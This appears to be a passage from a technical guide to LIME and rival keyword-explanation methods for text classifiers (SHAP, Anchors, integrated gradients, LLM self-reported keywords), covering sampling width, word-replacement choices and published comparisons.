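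A narrow width makes the explanation noisier because it reduces the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed sample weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 5,000 perturbed versions of a 30-word text, the effective sample size is about 3,200 at the default width but under 800 at 0.05. The ridge penalty is negligible at the default settings, but at a narrow width it may also begin to pull the word weights towards zero. In Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments at 0.05, the word weights for the decision tree were more spread out, although the words kept their order. For the linear model, the word weights were smaller than the 1.36 formula predicts, which they attribute to the formula's assumption of a wide neighbourhood and possibly to the penalty.

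If the width is too narrow for the sample size, different seeds give different weights. A width that is too wide is harder to notice, because the weights can be stable. The best sign is a surrogate that gives the original text a very different probability from the classifier's, or a keyword whose deletion moves the probability in the wrong direction. It makes sense to repeat the explanation at two or three widths, say 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35, with enough queries to keep the noise low at each. If a keyword's sign changes between widths, the explanation should include that change, since the word probably interacts with others in the text.

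### S-LIME and GLIME

*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021), one of several proposed versions of LIME that give steadier results, sets the sample size automatically. LIME's lasso procedure adds features one at a time. At each step, S-LIME tests whether the best candidate's lead over the runner-up is larger than sampling noise could explain. If it isn't, S-LIME estimates how many samples would be enough to distinguish the two, draws them and starts again, up to a maximum that the user sets.

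S-LIME was tested on tumour measurements, a mathematical function and hospital records, but not on text. The hospital test explained a neural network's sepsis predictions for two patients, based on 600 values per patient. Over 20 runs with 1,000 samples, ordinary LIME had an average Jaccard index between 0.17 and 0.37 for the top one to five features. With up to 100,000 samples, S-LIME scored between 0.78 and 1. Much of the improvement presumably comes from the extra samples, which ordinary LIME could also have used, but S-LIME adds a rule for when to stop sampling.

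Tan, Tian and Li (2023) argue in *GLIME* that LIME wastes most of its queries on inputs so far from the original that they get almost no weight. GLIME instead draws inputs near the original more often and gives every sample equal weight. One version, GLIME-Binomial, converges to the same feature weights as LIME but needs fewer samples.

Most of their tests used images, where the problem is much worse than in text. For an image with 20 regions, their formula gives a copy with half the regions removed a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, while the text package gives a half-deleted text a weight of 0.50. Tan and colleagues also tested GLIME-Binomial on 100 IMDB reviews with DistilBERT, and it was more stable than LIME at every width and sample size they tried, most clearly at small widths. However, they report that LIME's *R*² on these reviews was close to zero at a width of 0.25, which would be odd with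 the text package's distance measure and suggests that they used the image formula here too. With the package's default settings, the gain should be much smaller.

### When every query is expensive

*Green LIME* (2025) points out that a model is usually trained once, whereas explaining its predictions can multiply the computation for each prediction by 5,000. This hardly matters with a random forest. But if the classifier is a large language model that takes one second per call, and the calls run one after another, a single explanation takes about 83 minutes and the user pays for 5,000 calls.

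Interpreto, a newer library for explaining language models, generates only 100 perturbed texts by default, and the example on its documentation page, *LIME*, uses 20. At one second per call, 100 queries take less than two minutes. But cutting the sample from 5,000 to 100 increases the sampling error about sevenfold, other things being equal. Mardaoui and Garreau's weights varied greatly at 50 samples, even with a simple classifier and only 29 distinct words. If a text has more than 100 distinct words, the surrogate has more weights than queries, so the data cannot determine them all.

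Interpreto also samples differently, removing each word with a probability of 0.5, so nearly all the altered copies of a 100-word text lose between 35 and 65 words. By default it explains the model's raw scores (logits) instead of its probabilities, so a weight of 0.3 doesn't mean a change of 30 percentage points in probability. Weights from the two programs are therefore not comparable without changes to these settings.

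A user limited to a few hundred queries may do better to remove larger units. Interpreto can work with whole sentences, and a document of 15 sentences has only 15 weights to estimate. The result is no longer a keyword list, but it could show which sentences are worth a second, word-level run. Another option is to explain fewer predictions, with more queries for each. Ten explanations with 2,000 queries each use the same total as 200 with 100 each, and are more likely to stay similar when the seed changes.

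Some users stop using LIME for long texts. In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) noted how much computation LIME had needed to give stable results on long cancer pathology reports in their earlier work. They switched to a method that calculates weights from the network's gradients, which let them explain thousands of predictions but requires access to the model's internals.

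### How many keywords to show

How much evidence a short list leaves out depends on the text. In the tutorial notebook's explanation of a newsgroup message, the absolute values of the six weights add up to 0.458. "Posting", "Host" and "NNTP" account for 84% of that total, and adding "edu" brings it to 95%, so four keywords would have served the reader as well as six. In a long review whose label depends on dozens of mildly favourable words, six keywords might cover very little of the evidence. All six might also support the same label even if the classifier was nearly undecided, because many small weights for the other label were left out.

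Fitting the surrogate once with every word shows what share of the total weight the top *K* words account for. Averaging the weights over several runs first is better, because noise gives every unimportant word a small weight and these add up in a long text. The list can then end where the weights drop sharply, or where they become smaller than their variation between runs. If the sixth and seventh words have almost equal weights, a cut-off at six will make the list look unstable even when the weights barely change. Zhou and colleagues saw this with the tumour data, where either of two features of similar importance could come fifth, even under S-LIME.

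Changing *K* can also change which words are listed and what weights they get, as the weights did in "not good film". By default, the LIME package switches to a different selection rule above six keywords, so a list of six may contain words that are missing from a list of seven for the same text. To compare lists of different lengths, the user should set one selection method explicitly and use it for all of them.

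Readers should know what a keyword list leaves out, however long the list is. "The 6 strongest of 140 words" is a more accurate heading than "Why the classifier chose this label", and it takes up no more room.

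## Deciding what replaces a removed word

Most of the texts that LIME sends to a classifier are fragments such as "movie bad". A classifier that only counts words can treat a fragment like any other short text. A neural network, however, was trained on complete sentences, and that training did not determine what it should output for fragments. If the probability falls when "terrible" and a dozen other words are missing, the network may have relied on "terrible" or may be reacting to the broken text, and LIME's weight for "terrible" mixes the two effects.

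The classifier's score also depends on what replaces the removed words. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) describe a classifier that gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78. The score falls to 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, and to 0.61 when words from other texts fill the gaps, giving "gorgeous a seductive an".

### How classifiers respond to fragments

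In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. Their three models, all older than today's language models, answered questions about a passage, compared two sentences, or answered questions about a picture. The inputs shrank to about two words, usually with little loss of confidence. One model used a passage to correctly answer the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to the word "did" and the passage was left unchanged, the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

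Paid workers' scores on the passage questions fell from 81 to 32 when they received the shortened versions. When workers chose between a shortened input and one with words removed at random, they split almost evenly.

A model like this causes trouble for any method that deletes words. If it stays confident without "Tesla" and "money", those words will get low weights, and the list will look absurd. Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to the model rather than the explanation, because the model can make its prediction without those words. They trace the behaviour to overconfidence and reduced it by training the models further to make less confident predictions on shortened inputs. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed, and the shortened questions about passages grew from an average of 2.3 words to 5.0.

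Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that a trained model's output after a removal may have little to do with what the model learned, even though the removal did cause the output to change. Suppose someone trains BERT, a neural network for text, to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with a mask token, a special marker for a hidden word. Each word's weight in the explanation depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, which never occurred in the sentiment training. That output comes largely from the network's random starting values and other training choices, so a second training run could shift every word's weight even if the network learned the same things about the words.

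A deployed classifier's reaction to fragments is useful to someone who wants to know how it will handle truncated messages. But most readers of a keyword list want to know what the classifier learned to treat as evidence, and for them its reaction to fragments distorts the explanation.

Hase and colleagues propose training the classifier on incomplete texts too. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label and a random selection of words removed, usually most of them. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average across six collections but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words. Only the people who train a classifier can use this remedy, and the explanation then describes the retrained classifier. An auditor who has to explain the existing one must choose a better way to remove words.

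### Putting a marker in the gap

Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove words from the input of BERT and the related model RoBERTa, using sentences from film reviews and pairs of sentences. They removed the same random words each way and measured how far accuracy fell. It fell least when they inserted the mask token, or left the text alone but blocked the network's attention to the removed words. On the film reviews, RoBERTa's accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower with deletion than with blocked attention, and BERT's was up to 10.5 points lower when a word's internal numbers were replaced with zeros than with the mask token. Averaging over substitutes that a language model suggested was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

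Accuracy is only a rough guide to how strange a text is to the classifier. Even a fluent substitute can lower accuracy, for example by replacing "terrible" with "great".

The mask token probably works well for BERT because BERT was pretrained to predict masked words. The lone mask token in the sentiment example is a counterexample to the claim in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) that the mask token removes a word's meaning without creating inputs foreign to the model. Basu and Chakraborty avoid masking for large language models that generate text one token at a time, because it makes the models' output degenerate.

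BERT was not trained to treat LIME's placeholder, "UNKWORDZ", as a missing word. For BERT-type classifiers, the model's own mask token is a sensible replacement, which can be set with the package's "mask_string" option when "bow" is off.

### Removing phrases or chosen terms

Some words only make sense together. In the earlier example "not good film", LIME removed "not" and "good" separately, so it gave a weight to "film", which the classifier ignored. If LIME instead keeps or removes "not good" as one unit, the classifier outputs 0.2 with the phrase and 0.5 without it, whether or not "film" is present. The surrogate then fits perfectly, with a weight of −0.3 for "not good" and 0 for "film".

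Finding the phrases is difficult. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *LIME-LLM* that these methods usually need extra linguistic resources, such as a program that analyses sentence structure. The altered texts still have gaps, though in more sensible places.

Another option is to let LIME remove only certain terms. Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) tried this in *TT-XAI* on 467 hospital discharge summaries of kidney-stone patients, many over 6,000 tokens long. Their classifier predicted whether a patient's stay would be longer than the median. For each summary, one program picked out up to 512 key phrases, another picked out clinical terms, and LIME removed only words from the combined list.

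They then deleted the highest-weighted words step by step and measured the area under the probability curve, where a smaller area means the probability fell faster. The restricted version scored 0.668, against 0.742 for ordinary LIME. The comparison covers only 20 correctly classified long stays, so the result is promising but not firm. The gain may also have little to do with more natural text. Ordinary LIME has to estimate a weight for every distinct word in a very long document, while the restricted version estimates fewer weights from the same number of queries.

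The restriction seriously limits LIME's usefulness for finding a classifier's faults, because words outside the list cannot receive a weight, however much the classifier relies on them. Had LIME been limited to religious vocabulary in the newsgroup case, it could not have found "Posting". Miok and colleagues acknowledge that keyword extraction may drop subtle contextual signals. Their lists will also look more clinical than ordinary LIME's, partly because the keyword selection already favours clinical terms.

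### Having a language model fill the gap

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) proposed averaging the classifier's output over many substitutes for a word. A language model supplies the substitutes, and more likely ones count for more. The altered texts read naturally, but *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) found that a word that is easy to predict scores near zero even if the classifier depends on it heavily. In the sentence "it is a good stepping stone for director Sprecher", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979 as the missing word. Nearly 98% of the average therefore comes from the original sentence, so replacing "stepping" can change the classifier's average probability by at most about 0.02. When Pham, Bui and colleagues scrambled the classifier's weights three times, the scores of such words stayed near zero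 each time.

Pham and colleagues found no evidence that this averaging beats plain deletion when a method removes one word at a time. Natural substitutes did help LIME, which removes many words at once. Pham and colleagues had BERT fill each gap with the word it rated most likely, then retrained classifiers on texts without the highest-weighted words. Accuracy fell further than it did after removing ordinary LIME's keywords, which suggests that the new keywords carried more of the information. The new keywords did not agree any better with words that people had highlighted.

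#### LLiMe: free paraphrase

In *LLiMe*, Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025) point out that a classifier may assign all fragments of a text to the same class. For example, deleting words from a hostile review can make it neutral but will rarely make it favourable. LLiMe instead uses a large language model to write the altered texts, which may contain words that the original lacks. The classifier's outputs guide the writing so that the texts cover every class. LLiMe also returns the edits that would change the prediction most, which a list of the text's existing words cannot show.

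Paraphrasing makes it harder to weight individual words, because a paraphrase often changes several at once. Suppose every paraphrase of a review either keeps both "acting" and "terrible" or changes both, and changing both raises the probability of a positive label by 0.6. Weights of 0 for "acting" and −0.6 for "terrible" fit the data perfectly, but so do weights of −0.3 for each. More paraphrases of the same kind would not help to choose between these weightings.

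#### LIME-LLM: fixed words, generated fills

Mihaila and colleagues designed LIME-LLM to avoid this. For each new text, the program first chooses which words stay and records the choice as a row of ones and zeros, as LIME does. A language model then fills the gaps and must keep the chosen words exactly as they are. The classifier scores each text, and a linear surrogate supplies the weights as usual. The closeness score averages a measure of shared words and a measure of similar meaning.

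Each explanation uses only 20 generated texts. For ten of them, the language model must choose words that preserve the predicted label, which tests whether the remaining words can support that label. For the other ten, it must choose words that move the text towards a different label. In this second group, the gaps mainly replace words already thought to be important, such as strong sentiment words, and the instructions forbid synonyms so that "terrible" does not become "poor".

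A language model asked to change a text's label may fail to do so. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, found that language models write natural alternatives that often leave a BERT classifier's decision unchanged. LIME-LLM can still use such texts, because its surrogate learns from the classifier's actual output, but if none of them changed the label, the surrogate would learn little about the other side of the decision boundary.

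Twenty texts is also a small sample for fitting a surrogate. A sentence in SST-2, one of the datasets in the test below, has around 20 tokens, so the surrogate has about as many weights as texts to fit them to.

### How LIME-LLM performed

Mihaila and colleagues explained 150 predictions by BERT classifiers, 50 from each of three collections. SST-2 contains film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, HateXplain contains social-media posts labelled hateful, offensive or normal, and CoLA contains sentences labelled grammatically acceptable or unacceptable. They used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly and left out normal posts and acceptable sentences.

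The main score, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a word inside the human rationale has a higher weight than a word outside it, so random weights score about 0.5.

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

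Partition SHAP is a version of SHAP, and integrated gradients calculates weights from the network's internals. LIME-LLM scores highest on all three collections without using those internals.

The paper calls agreement with human rationales "fidelity", but this agreement measures plausibility. Basu and Chakraborty tested whether it correlates with their own measure of faithfulness for three language models. They detected no correlation, though about 400 texts per model may have been too few to detect a weak one.

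It is also unclear who produced the rationales. According to the main text of *LIME-LLM*, two people labelled the SST-2 and CoLA test sentences independently, but according to an appendix, they checked rationales that a language model had written. If the appendix is right, the score may favour a method that gets its texts from a similar language model.

LIME's own scores look suspicious. Mihaila and colleagues attribute the CoLA result to broken sentences providing no signal, but weights without any signal should score around 0.5, not 0.255. A score that low suggests a reversed ranking. This could happen if LIME explained class 1 throughout, as it does by default, because class 1 is usually "acceptable" in CoLA and "normal" in HateXplain. In SST-2, this default would reverse the ranking only for the negative half of the sentences, which would fit a score near 0.5. This explanation is a guess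 from the pattern, but until someone checks it, the reported gains of 34% to 135% over LIME are weak evidence that filling gaps works better than deleting words.

The comparison with integrated gradients avoids that problem, but the lead on SST-2 is only 0.016 on 50 sentences. On a second score, which depends more on whether the top-weighted words belong to the rationale, integrated gradients is ahead on SST-2, 0.483 to 0.425.

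LIME-LLM is much faster than LLiMe. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing all 20 texts in one response, the 150 explanations took 58 minutes, while LLiMe needed 11 hours and 3,550 calls. LLiMe also produced no valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because safety filters blocked paraphrases of toxic text. Before explaining a moderation classifier, it makes sense to test the filling model on toxic text.

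### What a weight means after a fill

When removed words are deleted, a word's weight describes how the classifier's output tends to change without that word. If a model fills the gap, the weight instead describes how the output tends to change when the model's choice replaces the word, and that choice depends on the surrounding words, the instructions and the model's training data.

Suppose a classifier ignores the word "film" but treats "mess" as strong evidence of a negative review. A language model asked to make "a good film" negative might write "a dull mess". The classifier responds to "mess", but the surrogate records only that "good" and "film" are missing, so "film" gets part of the credit for the original positive label.

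Deleting a word leaves unnatural text, but it is better for finding a classifier's faults than filling the gap with a language model, which may put the same word back. For example, if "Posting" is removed from the newsgroup header "NNTP-Posting-Host", a language model familiar with old internet messages would probably restore it. The classifier's output would then not change, and the spurious keyword would get a weight near zero.

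When Mihaila and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1 as the filling model, LIME-LLM's score on SST-2 fell from 0.681 to 0.578, below that of integrated gradients. With Gemini 3 Flash, the score was 0.682. The task was the same each time, so the drop with GPT-4.1 may reflect differences between the filling models more than anything about the classifier.

Anyone reporting an explanation that uses generated text should therefore name the filling model and its instructions, just as they should give the sample size and neighbourhood width for an ordinary LIME explanation. Repeating the explanation with deletion or a mask token also helps. A keyword that keeps its sign and a high rank in both versions is unlikely to be an artefact of the filling model. If a keyword appears only after filling, they should check the generated texts, and 20 are few enough for a person to read them all.

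## Choosing between LIME and other ways of picking keywords

Several methods besides LIME return a list of important words. Two methods can give the same word different weights, or even opposite signs, without either having failed, because each alters the text in its own way and so measures something different about the classifier.

| Method | Question it answers | Access needed | Cost for *d* distinct words |
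|---|---|---|---|
| One-word removal | What happens to the probability if only this word goes? | probabilities | *d* + 1 queries |
| LIME | Which weights best reproduce the outputs on many altered copies? | probabilities | 5,000 queries by default |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | What is each word's share of the difference between the full text and an empty one? | probabilities; some versions need the model's internals | 2<sup>d</sup> queries if exact, fewer with sampling |
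| Anchors | Which few words are enough to keep the label? | labels | varies, high for long texts |
| Integrated gradients | How much does each word add as the text gradually replaces a blank one? | the network's internals | usually tens of gradient calculations |
| Self-reported keywords | Which words does the model name when someone asks? | a model that follows instructions | one query or less |

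### Removing one word at a time

One-word removal, also known as occlusion, deletes a single word, queries the classifier again and records the difference:

weight of *w* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *w*)

In the "not good film" example, where the classifier gives the full text a 0.2 probability of being positive, the weights are

- "not": 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7
- "good": 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1
- "film": 0.2 − 0.2 = 0

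Each of these weights comes from deleting one word, so anyone can check it. The method is the right choice for questions about the effect of removing a single word, such as whether a spam filter would have let a message through without the word "invoice". LIME is a poor substitute for such questions because it rarely removes only one word.

The weights do not show what happens when several words are removed together. In the example, they add up to −0.8, but removing both "not" and "good" only raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5. The method can also miss important words. In the earlier review with both "terrible" and "awful", each word could get a weight of zero.

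One-word removal also requires an output that responds to small changes. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, used this method on ChatGPT's ratings of 100 sentences from film reviews. They had no access to the model's probabilities, so they asked it to state its confidence as a number. Removing a single word usually changed that number little or not at all, so there was little basis for ranking the words.

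### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper on game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To explain a prediction, the words become the players and the classifier's output becomes the payoff. Imagine starting with an empty text and adding its words one at a time in random order. Each word changes the probability when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

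φ<sub>w</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *f*(*S* ∪ {*w*}) − *f*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other words, including the empty set. |*S*| is the number of words in the set, and *f*(*S*) is the classifier's output when only those words remain. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in *S* arrive before *w*. For "good" in the three-word example, the terms are:

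| Words already present | Share of orders | Change when "good" arrives |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 |
| film | 1/6 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 |
| not | 1/6 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 |
| not, film | 1/3 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 |

"Good" comes before "not" in half of the orders and after it in the other half, so its value is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = +0.15. Adding "not" lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.3 if it comes before "good" and from 0.9 to 0.2 if it comes after, so its value is 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × (−0.7) = −0.45. Adding "film" never changes the probability, so its value is 0.

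The three values add up to −0.30, the difference between the full text (0.2) and the empty one (0.5). Sarpong and Commey (2026) call this property completeness in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods. Completeness makes Shapley values a good choice for someone who has to account for the whole prediction or wants to say what share of the evidence came from a certain group of words.

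But the values depend on the classifier's output for an empty text. If the classifier gave texts without "not" and "good" a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the value of "good" would rise to +0.25 and the value of "not" would become −0.35, even though the output for the review would be the same. Sarpong and Commey think the definition of an absent feature is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based methods. These methods therefore have all the same difficulties with deletion, mask tokens and generated fills.

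Calculating Shapley values exactly for a text with 30 distinct words would take 2³⁰ queries, more than a billion. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of faster methods. One of them, KernelSHAP, fits a linear surrogate to perturbed texts much as LIME does, but weights the texts so that the result approaches the Shapley values. Others use the internals of a particular kind of model. If researchers report only that they used SHAP, readers can't tell which version produced the weights or what it needed access to. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes SHAP as rigorous but slow, and LIME as giving up some precision for speed.

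### Why "good" changes sign

The three sets of weights for "not good film" look like this:

| Method | not | good | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word removal | −0.70 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Shapley values | −0.45 | +0.15 | 0 |
| LIME | −0.49 | +0.11 | +0.09 |

One-word removal compares two texts that both contain "not", so the weight of "good" reflects only its effect beside "not". Half of the comparisons behind the Shapley value leave out "not". In those, "good" adds 0.4, which outweighs the loss of 0.1 in the other half. LIME also fits its surrogate to many texts without "not", so it too gives "good" a positive weight.

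The formula from the LIME example makes the difference exact:

*f* = 0.5 − 0.2 × not + 0.4 × good − 0.5 × (not × good)

All three methods give "good" the 0.4 that it adds by itself, but they differ in how they assign the last term. One-word removal assigns the full 0.5 to "good" and again to "not", so its weights add up to too much. Shapley values split it equally, with 0.25 for each word. LIME assigns about 0.29 to each word, and its weight for "film" offsets part of the difference.

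All of these answers are correct. Deleting "good" from the review raises the probability slightly, as the −0.1 indicates, so one-word removal suits a writer who wants to know the effect of that edit. The +0.15 is the word's contribution to the change in probability from 0.5 for an empty text to 0.2 for this one. It does not predict that deleting "good" would lower the probability.

### Anchors: words that hold the label in place

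Two years after LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published Anchors, which returns a rule instead of weights. An anchor is a set of words from the text such that the classifier almost always gives the same label as long as those words stay. The text version makes altered copies that keep the anchor and replace each of the other words with the placeholder "UNK" with a probability of one half (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022, *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*).

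The *precision* of an anchor is the share of those copies that get the same label as the original. Its *coverage* is the probability that the rule applies to a copy made without protecting the anchor. By default, Anchors looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those with at least 95% precision.

The classifier labels "not good film" negative. If "not" stays, the probability of a positive review is 0.2 or 0.3 whatever happens to the other words, so the anchor "not" has 100% precision. Its coverage is 50%, because "not" remains in half of the unprotected copies. "Good" would be a bad anchor, with only 50% precision, because the label turns positive whenever "not" is removed. The pair "not good" also has 100% precision but only 25% coverage. With this way of sampling, the shortest rule always has the highest coverage, so Anchors returns "not".

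The method needs only the classifier's labels, so it works even when a service hides its probabilities. It suits a reader who wants a rule such as "if the message contains this word, the filter blocks it almost regardless of the other words". But the rule is based on altered copies of one message, so it may fail on a different message that contains the same word.

A short rule can also leave out most of what the classifier does. Lopardo and Garreau built a classifier that labels a review positive if it contains "good", or both "not" and "bad". Given a review with all three words, Anchors returned only "good", as it did for a classifier that looks only for "good". LIME gave weight to all three words and so distinguished the two classifiers.

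In another test the classifier required both "very" and "good". When "very" occurred four times, the anchor contained both words, but when it occurred five times, the anchor dropped "very", although the classifier still needed it just as much. If only "good" is protected, the label changes when every "very" disappears, which has a probability of (1/2)⁴ = 6.25% with four of them and (1/2)⁵ = 3.1% with five. The precision of "good" alone therefore rises from 93.75% to 96.9% and passes the 95% threshold. Lopardo and Garreau call this behaviour surprising and undesirable.

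They also tried logistic models, in which each word's contribution to a prediction is known exactly, and measured the overlap between each explanation and the words with the largest contributions. The average Jaccard index for Anchors was 0.67 on restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp and 0.22 on long IMDB reviews. LIME did better and was much faster on the long texts, taking less than a second per explanation while Anchors took about 34 seconds. The comparison is slightly unfair to Anchors, which is designed to find a minimal set of words sufficient for the prediction, and that set need not include the largest contributors. But it does show that Anchors is a poor choice for finding the most influential words.

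### Integrated gradients

A neural network's gradient gives the rate at which the output would respond to a tiny change in each of the numbers that represent a word. Integrated gradients adds up these rates along a path. It starts from a baseline text, for instance one made up entirely of padding tokens, and moves in small steps towards the numbers of the real text. For one such number *x*<sub>i</sub> with the baseline value *x′*<sub>i</sub>, the result is

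IG<sub>i</sub> = (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x′*<sub>i</sub>) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*x*<sub>i</sub> dα

where α is the distance travelled, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text. Adding up the results for all the numbers that belong to a word gives the word's weight.

If the values for "not" and "good" in "not good film" rise together from 0 to 1, and the formula for *f* holds in between, the slope for "good" is 0.4 − 0.5 × not. Since "not" averages one half along the path, the weight of "good" is 0.4 − 0.25 = +0.15. The same calculation gives −0.45 for "not", and both weights match the Shapley values. In a real network they may not match, because the points along the path are blends that no actual text produces, such as a word halfway between padding and "good".

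Integrated gradients needs access to the network's internals, so Huang and colleagues could not apply it to ChatGPT. Where that access is available, the method suits long documents and large numbers of predictions, because the number of steps does not have to grow with the number of words. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* reports that a related version needs an amount of computation between those of LIME and SHAP. As with deletion methods, the user has to decide how to represent a missing word, in this case by choosing a baseline. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the padding token both as the baseline for integrated gradients and as the replacement in one-word removal, which removes one reason for the two methods to disagree.

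With large language models, gradient methods can give most of the weight to tokens that aren't words. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) tried two other gradient-based methods on four open-weight models and found that the highest weights often went to structural tokens, such as the marker that opens every input. These tokens do matter to the network's processing, so the result may be faithful, but it is useless as a keyword list. Leaving them out is sensible as long as readers are told that the explanation ranks only the words of the text.

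### Asking a language model for its own keywords

If the classifier is a language model, the user can ask it which words were most important for the label. This takes very little computation and doesn't require access to the model's probabilities or internals. The answer usually sounds plausible, but the model generates the list of keywords the same way it generates any other text, so the list may not match what determined the label.

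Asking a model for an explanation can also change its classification. When Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT only for a label, it was right on 92% of the sentences. Accuracy was 88% when it had to give the label and then a weight for every word, and 85% when it had to give the weights first. An explanation obtained with one prompt may therefore describe a slightly different classifier from the one in use.

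In one of their examples, which resembles "not good film", ChatGPT correctly labelled a sentence negative that began "It's never a good sign" and ended with the film's star in a coma. It gave "good" a weight of +0.8, "never" −0.5 and "coma" −0.7. The 0.8 looks more like a rating of the word "good" in general than a measurement of its effect in this sentence. The weights also tended to be round numbers, with only about three to six different values in a sentence of 18 words. In tests of faithfulness, no method was clearly best among ChatGPT's weights, LIME and one-word removal.

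#### What later studies found

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) had two models name the most important word in a text, replaced that word with "[REDACTED]" and checked whether the label changed. The label changed in 12% to 25% of cases, depending on the model and the task (sentiment, news topics or the relation between two sentences).

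These figures are better than they look, because many labels do not depend on a single word. On the sentiment posts, Doi and colleagues also used one-word removal to find the word with the largest effect. Replacing that word changed the label in 34% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, compared with 12% and 13% for the words that the models named. One-word removal has an advantage on this test because it picks the word by making the same replacement. With only two labels, its score should be close to the highest that any method could reach with one word. If so, the models named a word that could change the label in more than a third of the cases where one existed.

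Doi and colleagues then trained the models to name the words that one-word removal had found. The smaller model's score on sentiment rose from 12% to 30%, but its score on news topics fell from 25% to 20%. Training on explanations can also change the classifier. In one of the styles they tried, the smaller model's accuracy on news topics dropped from 75% to 53%. Both models were built on Llama 2, released in 2023, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

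Brandl and Eberle got a more favourable result with newer models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. They masked the words that each model had named and measured how far the correct answer's lead in probability fell. On both film reviews and long news articles about forced labour, the lead fell fastest for the self-reported words, ahead of the gradient methods. But they had sorted the self-reported words by their measured effect, an advantage that the gradient methods did not have. In random order, the early drop was much weaker. So the models' lists contained influential words, but the ranking of those words came from the researchers' measurements. The comparison with human rationales is fairer because those words were sorted the same way, and the self-reported words did at least as well.

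Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that removing words is a suitable test for such models. The same prompt can produce different labels on different runs, and a missing comma can change an answer. A model may also keep predicting a sentiment after every sentiment word has been removed, perhaps because it relies on its own knowledge instead of the text. The first two objections are good reasons to repeat each test and to include harmless edits for comparison. The third seems less damaging, because if the label stays the same without the named words, the claim that it depended on them is doubtful, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out.

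There is also evidence that a model's explanations of its own behaviour are informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that self-explanations improved predictions of a model's behaviour on related inputs by 11% to 37% on their normalised scale, more than explanations written by other models did. They also judged 5% to 15% of the self-explanations highly misleading.

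A few keywords may tell readers less than a full sentence from the text. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a language model predicted how three smaller models would answer a second question about a passage. Telling it which word most influenced the first answer changed its accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.6 percentage points, while quoting the most influential sentence added 10 to 17 points. The task was question answering, not text classification, but the result suggests that sentences are worth trying when single words tell readers little.

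Self-reported keywords are quick to get and are best used as suggestions to test. The user can delete the named words from the text, first one by one and then all together, and keep as keywords those that affect the label.

### How often the methods disagree

*Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019) compares keywords on two review-sentiment tasks and on detecting fake hotel reviews. The researchers used support vector machines, boosted decision trees, BERT and an LSTM, an older neural network that reads words in sequence. For each model, they took the top words from LIME, from SHAP and from the model's own measure of importance. For the neural networks, that measure was attention, which is how much weight the network gives each word when it combines them.

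One example is a favourable Yelp review of a burrito restaurant. For the support vector machine, LIME and the built-in measure share five of their top ten words, a Jaccard index of 0.33. For BERT, the two lists share only the word "enough", an index of 0.05. LIME's list for BERT includes "fresh", "favorite" and "limited", while the attention list includes "ingredients", "dinner" and a full stop.

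Methods agreed less on the neural networks than on the older models, and LIME and SHAP agreed especially little on the LSTM. The methods usually agreed less on long texts than on short ones. Agreement wasn't much higher when only the top one or two words were compared, so the methods also disagree about which words matter most. Most pairs of keyword lists still overlapped more than random selections would, with SHAP on BERT as an exception.

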